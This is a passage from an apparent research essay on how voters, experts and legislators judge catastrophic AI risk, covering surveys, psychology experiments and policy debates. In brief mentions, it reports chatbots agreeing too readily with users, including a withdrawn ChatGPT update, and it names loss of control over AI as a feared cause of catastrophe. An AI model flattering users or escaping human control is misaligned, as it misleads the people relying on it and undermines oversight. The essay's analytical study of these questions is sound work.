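| Survivors' descendants have a very long and happy future | 77% | 67% |

The zebra and sterility versions tested whether people focus on the victims' suffering. When the disaster caused less suffering, or the victims weren't human, more people thought about what extinction would end, although the effect of the sterility version on Americans could have been due to chance.

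The reminder's effect is better evidence that people overlook the loss of humanity's future. Participants read that humanity could have a long future if some people survived but none if everybody died. They could have worked out the second half for themselves, yet the reminder raised the share of Britons who judged extinction uniquely bad by 27 points. But it may also have led participants to guess the answer the researchers wanted. It also included the possibility that survivors could recover, which the plain version didn't. Someone who assumed that civilisation would never recover from losing 80% of its people had a good reason to see little difference between the two catastrophes.

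Even after the reminder, half of the Britons and most of the Americans thought the first 80% mattered more. That isn't an error if they think a disaster is bad because of what it does to the people who are alive. By contrast, 86% of people who had made preventing extinction their main cause judged the second difference greater in the plain version. Schubert and colleagues also found that people who scored higher on a test of resisting intuitive but wrong answers were more likely to agree with Parfit. This is only slight evidence that he was right, because people who do well on such tests may also have different values.

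Extinction is 25% worse than a disaster that kills 80% of people if an official counts only those alive today, but it could be thousands of times worse if the official also counts all future generations.

### Why people may worry too much

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein coined the term "probability neglect" in a 2002 article. He argued that when a danger arouses strong emotions, people react to how bad the outcome would be and give little attention to how unlikely it is. An experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee (2001) shows the pattern. The median participant would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20, and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. For a painful electric shock, the amounts were $7 and $10. The higher chance of a shock was 99 times the lower one, but the median payment rose by less than half.

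It is reasonable to find a shock worse than losing $20, but people hardly responded to the probability, which looks like a mistake. The threat of human extinction could have the same effect on a legislator, who might support the same emergency law whether her advisers put the chance at 1% or 0.001%.

Sunstein's larger worry is that fear leads governments to overlook the dangers of their own precautions. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, although driving is more dangerous. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that this caused about 350 extra road deaths by the end of that year. A rule that delayed a useful medical AI system could similarly cause deaths, and nobody could identify the patients who died because of it. Sunstein wants governments to estimate probabilities, costs and benefits before they act. But he has also defended special precautions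 against the worst outcomes when nobody can estimate their probability.

Adam Thierer argued in a 2013 article on "technopanics" that critics repeatedly exaggerate the dangers of new information technology and that people usually adapt to it. The psychologist Amy Orben (2020) describes a cycle in which radio, comic books, video games and social media each caused alarm about young people, and researchers started over each time.

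This history is a good reason to be sceptical of sudden alarm about what chatbots do to children's attention. It is less relevant to catastrophic AI risk, because nobody had a plausible account of how comic books could kill millions of people. Leaded petrol and asbestos turned out to be more harmful than most governments had assumed, and if we chose our examples from technologies like those, we would conclude that people usually worry too little.

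The availability heuristic can also lead people to worry too much, because films and novels supply vivid examples of machines turning on humans. An academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that such stories make superintelligence easy to talk about, but that this doesn't mean the greatest risk lies there. For news coverage, *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of three decades of *New York Times* articles that found more positive coverage of AI than negative, and a more recent one that found headlines became increasingly negative after the launch of ChatGPT.

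### Reading about a danger and living with it

Yudkowsky and Wiener seem to predict the opposite of what Sunstein does, but the three are partly describing people who learned about a danger in different ways. Hertwig and colleagues tested the effect of this difference by giving 100 students in Israel a series of choices between gambles. Half read the odds. The other half saw two buttons and could press each as often as they liked to see what it paid before making one choice for real money.

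In one problem, students could lose 3 points for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 32, which loses slightly more on average (3.2 points). The choice resembles a decision about a safety rule, which has a definite downside and prevents an unlikely disaster. Among students who read the odds, 64% accepted the certain loss, compared with only 28% of those who learned them by pressing buttons. Only about 25 students in each group saw any one problem, but the groups differed in the predicted direction on all six problems.

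The readers' choices fit prospect theory, in which people give small probabilities too much weight. Someone can believe a disaster has a 1% chance and still act as though it had a 5% chance. The students who pressed buttons acted as though the rare event were less likely than it was.

The main reason is that the typical student pressed each button about seven times, and there is a 48% chance that seven presses will never produce an event that happens 10% of the time. Across the six problems, 78% of students saw the rare event less often than its true frequency would predict. They may have reasoned quite well from a small and misleading sample.

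*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) later combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. The gap was robust, and small samples were its largest cause. But removing nearly all of the sampling error didn't eliminate the gap, so people must also treat the two kinds of information somewhat differently.

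Experience can override a description of the odds that people have already read. When people choose repeatedly between losing 1 point for certain and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20, they tend to take the certain loss at first, but they switch to the gamble after fewer than five rounds with feedback.

An official who regulates a dangerous industry for 30 years has a 74% chance of never seeing a disaster that happens in 1% of years. If he never sees one, he will conclude from experience that the precautions are a waste of money. A new colleague who has just read a report on such a disaster may look at the same risk and want to shut the industry down.

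Many people learn about AI risk from both description and experience. No one has lived through an AI catastrophe, so people know about it only from descriptions. But they may also have used chatbots hundreds of times without anything terrible happening, and developers have released many models without a catastrophe. Those experiences provide little evidence about the chance of a rare failure, and even less about more capable future systems. We might therefore expect a minister to be alarmed after a briefing and grow complacent over the following months, even if the danger hasn't changed.

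That is an extrapolation from small gambles. The rarest event in the experiment by Hertwig and colleagues had a probability of 2.5%, and many estimates of AI catastrophe are far lower. Kahneman and Tversky noted that people may either exaggerate extremely small probabilities or ignore them. We therefore can't predict from psychology whether a legislator who reads "0.1%" will care too much or too little.

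Researchers could test whether legislators neglect probability or scope by randomly varying what a briefing tells them. It would put the chance of a disaster at either 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000, and the death toll at either 1 million or 100 million. Each legislator would then say how much they would spend to prevent it. They would be neglecting probability if only the death toll changed their answers, and insensitive to scope if only the probability did. It isn't clear that anyone has done this with legislators and AI.

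### How voters and experts rate the danger

*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 396 US voters and 118 AI researchers. It covered 18 risks over the next decade or two, ranging from biased hiring to human extinction. Voters rated the risks as more likely and more damaging than the researchers did. They also gave higher probabilities for the three existential risks: extinction, the collapse of civilisation and an oppressive world government run by AI. A larger share of voters than researchers wanted to slow AI development.

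Voters may have exaggerated the risks because the subjects were frightening, as probability neglect would predict, or researchers may have played down dangers they have an incentive to minimise because they may be helping to create them. Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention both explanations and say they can't tell from their data which is right. Only about 1.5% of the 8,000 researchers they contacted finished the survey, so those who did may not be typical of the field. Participants also spent at most about 16 seconds on each question about a risk or policy, which is little time to consider something as serious as the end of civilisation.

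Both groups rated the existential risks as much less likely than economic or ethical ones, but more damaging. So voters can distinguish how bad a risk is from how likely it is when surveyed about each separately. They might still confuse the two when deciding which law to support.

Brauner and colleagues found a similar gap when they surveyed 1,100 members of the public in Germany and 119 academic AI experts, most of them German. Each person rated 15 of 71 statements about AI in ten years' time, on a six-point scale from "will not happen" to "will happen". They published the averages on a scale from −100 to +100, which readers could easily mistake for percentages. On the original scale, the public's average for "AI destroys humanity" was 3.0 and the experts' was 1.6. For "AI can no longer be controlled by humans", the averages were 4.0 and 2.9.

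Unsure or bored participants tend to answer near the middle, which raises the average rating for any very unlikely event. But this can't easily explain the whole gap. If the attentive members of the public had agreed with the experts about AI destroying humanity, about three quarters of the public would have had to answer at random to produce an average of 3.0. Over all 71 statements, the experts expected more to happen than the public did, so the public wasn't simply giving high ratings to everything.

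The German public therefore takes the possibility of an AI disaster more seriously than experts do. But its answers about how bad a disaster would be look more like scope insensitivity. The researchers asked people to assume that each development came true and to rate it from negative (1) to positive (6). The public gave the destruction of humanity an average of 2.4 and AI supervising people's private lives 2.2, a difference that could easily be chance. Experts gave them 1.5 and 1.8. Perhaps people answered too quickly to take in what "destroys humanity" meant. Some may also have sincerely held the view they gave, since almost a third of the Americans in Coleman and colleagues' 2022 survey didn't consider extinction a bad outcome.

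These surveys can't show that the public overestimates the danger. Nobody knows the true probability, and a different answer format might have produced very different numbers, as with other questions about extinction. The surveys are decent evidence against the idea that ordinary people dismiss catastrophic AI risk because they have never seen an AI catastrophe.

### Whether extinction stories crowd out present harms

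Even if people don't exaggerate the danger, talk of extinction could distract them from harms that AI already causes. One expert in Field's survey wrote that "the biggest risk is that people rule out" catastrophe, but another thought the most pressing risk was corporations using AI unethically. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how the public should assess such risks, discusses a *Nature* editorial that called for an end to talk of "tomorrow's AI doomsday" because AI poses risks today.

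Legislators have made the same argument. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee in Britain said that apocalyptic concerns about AI were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. The committee also said that it couldn't rule out catastrophic risks and noted a lack of early warning signs. By the logic of expected loss, an unlikely danger may still deserve money and attention, depending on how bad it would be and whether anything would reduce it.

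*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested the argument with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about present harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated various dangers.

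The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which was borderline statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. But in the third and largest experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. That result makes a fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. In every group, people considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

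The experiments are good evidence that a few headlines don't make people forget about biased software or lost jobs. They can't show what years of such coverage would do. Participants could also worry about both kinds of risk without giving anything up, but a committee with time for one hearing has to choose a subject. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the result doesn't show what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

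*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) also questions whether extinction talk has had much effect on institutions. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the hype and investment in AI than extinction talk, which some critics blame for both. The paper accepts that talk of extinction could distract if it concerned only abstract future systems and openly played down present harms. AI experts' worries don't seem to have narrowed to a single danger. When the experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* picked their top three concerns from its 24 risks, the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got only 27%.

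Researchers would have to count hearings, staff and money to settle the question for governments. If a legislature held more hearings on extinction and fewer on discrimination or fraud, that would fit the critics' argument, although the change could have other causes. If it held more of both, interest in one danger may have drawn attention to the other.

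## Taking in evidence, advice and public opinion

Legislators can correct a mistaken view of AI only if they learn from the studies, briefings, polls and advisers they consult. How far they change their minds should depend on how strong the new evidence is, not on whether they like its conclusion. Researchers have tested how both affect officials, but mostly with questions about school programmes, elder care and local laws. The few studies that involve AI measured officials' attention or opinions rather than how well they learned.

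### Two studies with the same result

A minister thinks a company's filter blocks about 40% of requests for help with building weapons, and she is 95% sure the true figure is between 20% and 60%. Then a new study estimates the figure at 60%. The study's 95% confidence interval, the range of values that fit its data reasonably well, might run from 50% to 70% if the study was large, or from 20% to 100% if it was small.

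The standard rule for combining an old belief with a new result is:

new estimate = old estimate + k × (study's result − old estimate)

Here k is the variance of the old belief divided by the sum of the old belief's variance and the study's. Variance, a measure of uncertainty, is the square of the standard deviation, and a 95% range extends about two standard deviations either side of the estimate. The minister's belief has a standard deviation of 10 points, so its variance is 100. The large study has a standard deviation of 5 points and a variance of 25, so k is 100/125, or 0.8. She should move four fifths of the way to the study's result, from 40% to 56%. The small study has a variance of 400, so k is only 0.2 and she should move to 44%.

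If she moved to 50% whichever study she read, she would learn too little from the large one and too much from the small one. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, tested whether people make this mistake, which they call variance neglect. They surveyed 400 people, mostly at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, such as programme officers and mid-level ministry staff, and the rest were researchers or aid agency staff. Participants estimated how much cash payments or free school meals would raise school enrolment, and how likely larger and smaller effects were. They then saw the results of two imaginary studies and estimated again.

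The policymakers expected larger effects than the researchers did and were more certain of their estimates, although they said they knew less about such programmes. Their optimism wasn't clearly a mistake, because studies of cash payments had found an average rise of 4.4 percentage points, counting only results between 0 and 10, and the policymakers' estimates were spread around similar values. Published results may be too high, though, because journals prefer striking findings. The policymakers' certainty is harder to defend, since their best guesses differed a good deal.

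People also learned more from good news. When a result was better than they had expected, they closed about 17 percentage points more of the gap between their old estimate and the result than when it was worse by the same amount. If officials treat AI safeguards the same way, a report that a filter works will change their minds more than an equally reliable report that it fails.

The evidence for variance neglect is less solid, because the effect was clear in only one of the three main comparisons. Participants did respond to precision when they decided how to divide real money. Those who saw wide confidence intervals gave 8.4 percentage points less to cash payments and 5.7 points more to further research. Only 55% of the new estimates fell between the old estimate and the studies' result. The rest overshot the result or moved away from it, which suggests that some people misunderstood the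 task or had trouble with the sliders they used to answer.

Vivalt and Coville calculated how the two biases would affect someone who read six typical studies of a programme. That person would expect an effect of 4.5 percentage points, slightly more than the 4.1 an unbiased reader would expect. But their 95% range would be 2.2 points wide instead of 3.2, so they would be much too sure of their estimate. The biases were about the same size in policymakers and researchers, though the study had so few policymakers that it could have missed a moderate difference.

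### Sample sizes and local experts

Officials may respond better to a study's precision when they see a sample size rather than a confidence interval. Vivalt and Coville gave 877 online workers 100 tokens each to spend on study results that would help them win a bonus. Someone who valued information correctly would have paid about 40 tokens for the most precise result and 5 for the least precise. The workers paid 22 and 17 when the offer described precision with a confidence interval, and 26 and 15 when it gave the equivalent sample size. They also paid more for a result with a 99% confidence interval than for the same result with a 95% interval, although the two contain the same information.

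Studies also suggest that officials pay attention to sample size. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2019), which involved 2,150 Brazilian municipalities, found that mayors and other local officials valued larger studies more and changed their beliefs when they learned the results. Nakajima (2021) found that American education officials also preferred larger studies but had no preference between experiments and observational studies, in which researchers only record what happens.

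AI companies can easily report how many times they tested a model. An announcement that a model never helped a tester build a weapon means little if testers made only 20 attempts, because a model that helped 14% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of never helping in 20 attempts. If the model never helped in 2,000 attempts, the same standard would rule out rates above about 0.15%.

A large sample can still mislead an official who ignores how the company collected it. A million ordinary conversations without a dangerous answer are weak evidence of what a determined attacker could get from the model, and a few hundred attempts by skilled testers might be better evidence. So it matters that the education officials didn't distinguish between kinds of study. Training can help. According to VoxDev's *Training policymakers in econometrics*, deputy ministers in Pakistan responded more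 to evidence about causes after studying the statistical methods economists use to find them. The two-minute lesson on overconfidence improved a different skill, matching certainty to accuracy.

Officials also give a lot of weight to where advice and evidence come from. In *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions* (Vivalt, Coville and KC, 2024), policymakers chose between hypothetical school programmes. They would accept an effect on enrolment 5.4 percentage points smaller if a local expert recommended the programme, and 6.4 points smaller if the evidence came from their own country. Most such programmes raise enrolment by less than 5.4 points.

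Discounting foreign evidence can be sensible for schools, because a programme that works in Mexico may fail in Senegal. It makes less sense for some questions about AI. A model that can explain how to make a pathogen can do so in any country, so a minister would have no good reason to discount a foreign laboratory's tests of that ability. But she might need local advice on whether her country's hospitals could cope with an outbreak.

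### Evidence that contradicts a politician's views

Motivated reasoning means judging evidence by whether it supports what one already believes or wants. In *Motivated reasoning and policy information*, Christensen and Moynihan (2020) tested for it in 889 Danish city councillors and 2,109 members of the public. Each person saw a table showing how many users were satisfied and dissatisfied with each of two elder-care providers, and had to say which provider did better. They needed to work out the percentage of satisfied users, which was 83.0% for one provider and 74.7% for the other.

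When the table called the providers A and B, people's political views made no clear difference to their answers. Other participants read that one provider was municipal and the other private. Danish parties have argued about private provision of public services for more than two decades. In this group, supporters of public provision did worse at the arithmetic when the private provider had the better results, and supporters of private provision did worse when the municipal provider had them.

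Christensen and Moynihan then tried a remedy that had reduced other biases in ordinary people. They told some participants in advance that they would have to justify their answer to someone who disagreed. The table shows their estimates of how likely people with the strongest views were to answer correctly.

| Group | Evidence supports their view | Evidence contradicts it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
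| Politicians | 92% | 57% | 35 points |
| Politicians who had to justify their answer | 98% | 44% | 54 points |
| Public | 83% | 32% | 51 points |
| Public who had to justify their answer | 81% | 47% | 34 points |

Having to justify an answer made the politicians more biased. The public improved, but that result was less certain and was no longer statistically significant when the researchers included people who had failed an attention check. In a separate experiment about schools, politicians who had to justify their answers looked at the information for 21% longer, so the requirement does seem to make them work harder. They may have used the effort to look for ways to defend their position.

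The request made no clear difference to councillors elected the year before, but it increased the bias among those who had served at least five years. These longer-serving councillors also tended to bring up other considerations, such as fairness or staff training, when the numbers contradicted their views. Christensen and Moynihan suggest that politicians learn on the job to defend fixed positions, because voters punish inconsistency. The researchers looked for this difference between new and experienced councillors after seeing the main result, so it needs another test.

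The question was which of these two providers had done better according to the table, so the answer depends only on the percentages. A councillor might object that one table shouldn't overturn what he has learned from years of dealing with real providers. That would be a fair reply if the question had been which kind of provider is generally better.

More evidence doesn't necessarily help either. Aarhus University's *Attitudes trump facts in Danish politics* describes an earlier set of experiments in which Danish politicians showed the same pattern on schools, road maintenance and rehabilitation after surgery. The results were largely the same among voters. In one experiment, the researchers gave some politicians more statistics that all pointed to the same answer. The researchers expected this to reduce the influence of prior attitudes, but it increased it.

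A parliamentary hearing on AI resembles the condition that made the Danish politicians worse, because members have to defend their positions in front of opponents. A committee could ask its members to write down privately what a set of test results shows before they debate how to respond. Nobody has shown that this works for politicians. Accountability may work better when it concerns a specific false statement. Christensen and Moynihan cite an experiment in which American state legislators received letters warning that false claims could damage their reputations and lose them votes. Fact-checkers later gave those legislators fewer negative ratings.

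### Evidence that changed politicians' minds

American evidence is more encouraging. For *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?* (2021), the political scientist Nathan Lee told state and local policymakers what experts had found on three policy questions. Some findings suited Republicans and others Democrats. Policymakers moved their beliefs and policy preferences towards the evidence whether or not it suited them. Hicks, Bondi and colleagues, in *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?*, re-ran the analysis and found it "nearly perfectly replicable". This rules out most mistakes in Lee's calculations, but it doesn't show whether a new group of officials would respond the same way.

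A later experiment also varied the quality of the evidence. Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?* reports how 232 elected local officials responded to evidence on four policies, two that conservatives tend to favour and two that liberals do. Strong evidence, from several large studies, raised support for a policy by about one point on a seven-point scale. Weak evidence, such as a news story about one small programme, barely changed it. Conservatives found even strong research on cash assistance less persuasive, but ideology made little difference to how officials rated the evidence on policing and self-defence laws.

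The Danish and American findings can both be right, partly because the experiments measured different things. The Danish experiments show how much prior views distort the reading of a table, while Lee's shows which way opinions move after people learn what experts concluded. If 80% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans support a rule, and new evidence raises those figures to 90% and 40%, both parties have responded equally but are still 50 points apart. Lee and three colleagues had earlier compared officials with the public and found a similar pattern. The officials knew more political facts, but their factual beliefs were as divided by party as the public's.

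The tasks also differed. Lee's participants read a conclusion backed by experts, which is hard to misread. The Danes had to work out the conclusion from raw numbers, and people who dislike their first answer can keep calculating until they find one they prefer. Private provision was also a long-running party dispute in Denmark, whereas many local policy questions in the United States get little national attention. Some of Lee's policymakers may have guessed the survey's purpose and wanted to seem open-minded. That is harder to do in the Danish test, which has a right answer.

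These differences matter for how experts should present evidence on AI. A briefing with a stated conclusion and a list of who agrees with it is closer to Lee's experiment, while a briefing with a table of test results is closer to the Danish one. Legislators seem more likely to take in the clear conclusion, but they then have to trust whoever wrote it, and AI experts disagree about much more than the experts on Lee's three questions did.

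### Whether AI has become a party issue

If motivated reasoning is strongest where parties have fixed positions, we would expect legislators to read evidence about AI more fairly before their parties take sides. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff studied American legislators during such a period in *How New Issues Become Polarized*. They surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and examined debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They found broad support for regulation in both parties, even for some of the more controversial kinds. Neither party was closely associated with the issue yet, and legislators often deferred to academics whom both sides trusted.

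They argue that this agreement later weakened as people linked AI to subjects on which the parties already disagreed, lobbying became better organised, and proposals moved from general principles to strict rules. The survey can't show a change because the researchers ran it only once, and only about 2% of the legislators they contacted took part. The evidence for growing division comes from the debates and from later events and polls. The small Ohio poll of March 2026, in which Democrats favoured federal regulation far more than Republicans did, is consistent with that division.

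The parties disagree about how much government should regulate companies in general, so a party split over AI laws doesn't prove that anyone is reasoning badly. Researchers could test for bad reasoning by adapting the Danish experiment. Legislators would see a table of dangerous incidents at two groups of AI companies and say which group had the lower rate. Half would see the groups labelled A and B, and the other half would read that the government required safety tests in one group and left them voluntary in the other. If supporters and opponents of regulation gave different answers only when they knew which group had required tests, their politics would be affecting how they read the numbers. No such study of AI seems to exist.

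### Getting legislators' attention

Evidence can't change a legislator's mind if her office ignores it. In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 American state legislative offices about AI policy. Some emails contained expert information, some told a story and others only described the think tank. They measured engagement by counting clicks on links and how many offices signed up for or attended an online seminar. Compared with the plain description, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%. The difference between the two was too small to show that either worked better.

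These increases are relative, so if 100 in every 1,000 offices had responded to the plain email, about 128 would have responded to the expert information and 134 to the story. The experiment randomly assigned the emails to a very large group of real offices, so it is good evidence about attention. It didn't measure what anyone learned or came to believe, and the person who clicked may often have been an aide.

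The result is mildly worrying if we want legislators to judge rare dangers well. A story about one patient harmed by medical software can get their attention as easily as a summary of a thousand cases, but only the summary shows how common the harm is. Someone briefing legislators could open with the story and then say how typical it was. Offices in states with less experience of AI policy engaged more with both kinds of email, so legislators who are new to the subject seem willing to consider it.

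Some campaigners report much bigger effects from meeting politicians in person. ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on the most powerful AI systems, reports briefing more than 140 British parliamentarians, and over 100 have backed its call for binding regulation. This shows that many politicians will listen to the case for catastrophic AI risk and publicly support it, but without a control group we can't tell how many the briefings persuaded. Parliamentarians who accept a meeting may already be worried, and ControlAI has an interest in describing its campaign as a success.

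ControlAI could test its briefings without turning anyone away. Of the parliamentarians who have agreed to a meeting, it could brief a randomly chosen half first and have an independent pollster survey all of them before the rest are briefed. Any difference between the two halves would then be due to the briefing or to chance. The pollster should ask what members now know and how likely they think various outcomes are, instead of counting signatures, which members might give out of politeness.

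Audience surveys, like the one at the Harvard event on AI risk in March 2026, have a similar weakness because the respondents chose to attend. Surveying an audience before and after a talk can show whether those people changed their minds, but not whether the talk would change the mind of a legislator who would never have attended.

### What politicians think voters want

Politicians are also often wrong about what voters think. In surveys from 2012 and 2014, 3,765 American politicians estimated their constituents' views on nine issues. David Broockman and Christopher Skovron found that politicians from both parties, but especially Republicans, greatly overestimated support for conservative policies. A later study of 866 politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland found the same bias. On foreign policy, the American elites described earlier thought the public was more isolationist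 than it was.

Broockman and Skovron suggest that politicians hear from an unrepresentative sample of voters. Conservatives had been contacting legislators more often in those years, so a legislator who judged public opinion from her letters would have made a fairly ordinary sampling mistake. Estimating how often chatbots fail from the complaints a company receives would be a similar mistake.

Giving politicians accurate figures doesn't always correct their beliefs. Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter invited 2,346 American legislators to look at an online summary of public opinion in their districts. Only 11% opened it despite repeated reminders, and those who did were no more accurate about their constituents' opinions afterwards.

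An earlier experiment in New Mexico worked better. Daniel Butler and David Nickerson polled voters about a spending proposal that the legislature was about to decide on, and sent a random half of the legislators the results for their districts. Those who received the results were more likely to vote the way their constituents wanted. Perhaps legislators find a single number about an upcoming vote more useful than a website about many issues, though the experiments also measured different outcomes, knowledge in Kalla and Porter's and votes in Butler and Nickerson's.

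No one seems to have measured whether politicians misread public opinion on AI. A legislator who mostly hears from technology companies may wrongly think that voters want faster progress, while one who gets many letters from a campaign may wrongly think that voters are terrified of extinction. Guessing voters' views from their party loyalty can also mislead. Jacobson and colleagues cite a survey in which Democrats were more willing to support police use of AI for controversial purposes such as predicting crime, even though they trusted the police less.

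The error is also hard to measure, because people's answers about a new subject depend on how the question is asked. In an experiment from around 1940, 62% of Americans said that the government should not "allow" public speeches against democracy, but only 46% said it should "forbid" them, although the two answers have the same practical effect. Similarly, a poll asking whether the government should "allow" companies to build AI that is smarter than people would probably find more support for a ban than one asking whether it should "forbid" them to. The public's two very different answers to the Forecasting Research Institute about extinction are an extreme example of this effect.

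A researcher would therefore have to ask voters one exact question about AI and then ask legislators to guess how voters in their district had answered it. If the legislators answered a vaguer question, such as whether voters "support regulation", they could appear wrong only because they had a different question in mind. A legislator who gets a poll from a lobbyist can likewise look up the full question, the possible answers and who paid for the poll. A result that appears only under one wording is a poor guide to what voters would think of an actual law.

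### Asking a chatbot

Policymakers can now get advice on AI from chatbots. Most of the Ohio legislators who answered the 2026 poll already used AI in their work. A chatbot can explain a technical report to a legislator with no expert on her staff, even late on the night before a vote. But officials who use chatbots to judge catastrophic risk may all be getting the same answer.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, a paper from November 2026, asked 241 models from 33 developers the question from the survey of AI researchers. The models' median answer was 10%, and 90% of their answers were between 3.5% and 15.8%. The corresponding range among the researchers was 0% to 70%. A minister who consulted only chatbots would think there was a consensus, although the people who study AI are deeply divided.

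As with surveys of researchers, collecting many answers from models doesn't remove an error that the answers all share, though the models' agreement can look like precision. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, and their developers train them in similar ways to answer sensitive questions. The models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations.

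It isn't clear where the 10% comes from. The newest survey of AI researchers also had a median of 10%, but AI Impacts published it in September 2026, and half the models had been released before March, so their answers can't have come from it. The figure may be a compromise between the earlier survey's median and its mean, or a round number that many people use for a serious but unlikely danger.

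The answers also depended on the model. Typical estimates rose from about 7% among the cheapest models to 13% among the most expensive. The paper suggests that more capable models may be better at judging what AI can do, but notes that nothing in its data shows this. Two government departments could therefore reach different estimates of extinction risk because one used a more expensive model. More reasoning time barely changed the models' estimates, so telling a chatbot to think harder would be a poor way to check its answer.

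The models agreed even more about what would cause a catastrophe. They chose loss of control over AI in 88% of answers and deliberate misuse in almost none. The question asked for a single main cause, so this doesn't mean that they would rate misuse as harmless. But ministries that relied on the models to set priorities could all neglect misuse risks such as biological weapons.

Shared errors are hard for a minister to notice. Suppose three aides are asked to estimate the risk, and each consults a different chatbot and writes up the answer in their own words. The minister receives three memos with an estimate of 10% and feels reassured that her staff agree, but she has roughly one source. If a think tank and a journalist have also used chatbots, she may hear the same number twice more that week. Human advisers can share errors too, for example when they have all read the same report, but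 they usually have different training and experience, and the minister can ask them what they read.

Chatbots may also strengthen motivated reasoning, because they tend to agree with the user. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT that had made it too agreeable. If one aide asks why fears about AI are exaggerated and another asks why they are justified, each will probably get a fluent list of reasons. Both may think that they have consulted a neutral expert. They would do better to ask for the strongest case on each side without revealing their own view, and then check the sources.

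Legislators might ask a chatbot about a law that would regulate the company that trained it. Even if the company doesn't plant favourable answers, ordinary choices about how cautious or cheerful the model should sound could affect its answers about risk. A committee can limit this influence by having its advisers write down their own estimates and reasons before they consult a chatbot. It can then use the chatbot for tasks whose results someone can check, such as finding the page where a company reports how many times it ran a test.

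## Whether reasoning errors explain what governments have done

By early December 2026 the US Congress had passed no general law on the safety of the most powerful AI models, although members of both parties had raised the danger in hearings since at least June 2025. In Britain, the Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the companies that build these models, but the government had published no bill by January 2026. Poor reasoning may not explain this, because politicians who reason well can also respond weakly, late or erratically. People who think catastrophic AI risk is high may blame poor reasoning, while anyone who thinks the risk is negligible will see little to explain.

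### Four explanations

Politicians may misjudge the danger. Yudkowsky and Wiener both argued that people neglect catastrophes they have never seen. If they are right, a legislator might ignore years of technical warnings until a dramatic story frightens her into supporting whatever bill is available. She would make this mistake in private as well as in public. Correcting it should change her vote even if her donors, voters and party leaders want the same things as before.

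Others blame incentives, including scarce time. In September 2026 Paul Williams, who runs a think tank, complained that the Senate committee responsible for technology had scheduled no hearings on AI for the next four months and was giving priority to a bill on college sports, according to Common Dreams. A lesson in probability wouldn't change the vote of a legislator who is responding to these incentives. We would expect her behaviour to depend on things unrelated to the danger, such as the date of the next election and whether she is about to retire.

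Many opponents of new rules believe that slowing down would be worse. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, told the Daily Caller News Foundation in 2025 that if America lost the AI race, China would "have the dominant economic position for the next generation". Some Democrats agree about the stakes. At the June 2025 hearing, Ritchie Torres said that the first country to build superintelligent AI would probably set the rules for the rest of the world.

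This argument can be sound. Suppose a licensing law would cut the chance of an American company causing a catastrophe by 0.5 percentage points, but would make China 10 points more likely to build the most powerful systems first. If a Chinese lead would add 5 points to the chance of catastrophe, the law would add 10% of 5 points, or 0.5 points, cancelling its benefit. But a law that only required companies to report accidents might make a Chinese lead 1 point more likely, which would add only 0.05 points. That law would be worth passing even if it prevented only a fifth as much danger as the licensing law, or 0.1 points.

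A politician who believes the argument should therefore accept rules that hardly slow American companies or that also bind Chinese ones, and should be reluctant to sell China powerful chips. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, Cruz warned that regulation would put America behind China but praised a narrow law against deepfake pornography. Jack Clark of Anthropic disputed how much safety slows companies down, telling the June 2025 hearing that seat belts and airbags had helped carmakers sell more cars, though his company also profits if customers believe this.

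Finally, some people think nobody knows enough yet to write good rules. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute defended a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws because it put "getting regulation right over getting it fast", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*. Someone who holds this view consistently should want to fund research and testing, prefer laws that are easy to reverse, and change her mind when good evidence arrives, even if it is undramatic. Ten years seems too long for that purpose because the evidence about AI changes every few months. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the ban, as Government Technology's *Senate Drops AI Moratorium From Big Beautiful Bill* reports.

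### Votes for relief but not for preparation

There is good evidence that incentives alone can make a government underprepare. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared the votes of American counties in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending on natural disasters in each county over the previous three years. Some of this money was for relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, and the rest was for preparedness, such as flood control. They adjusted for national swings and looked at changes within each county, so permanent differences between counties can't explain their findings.

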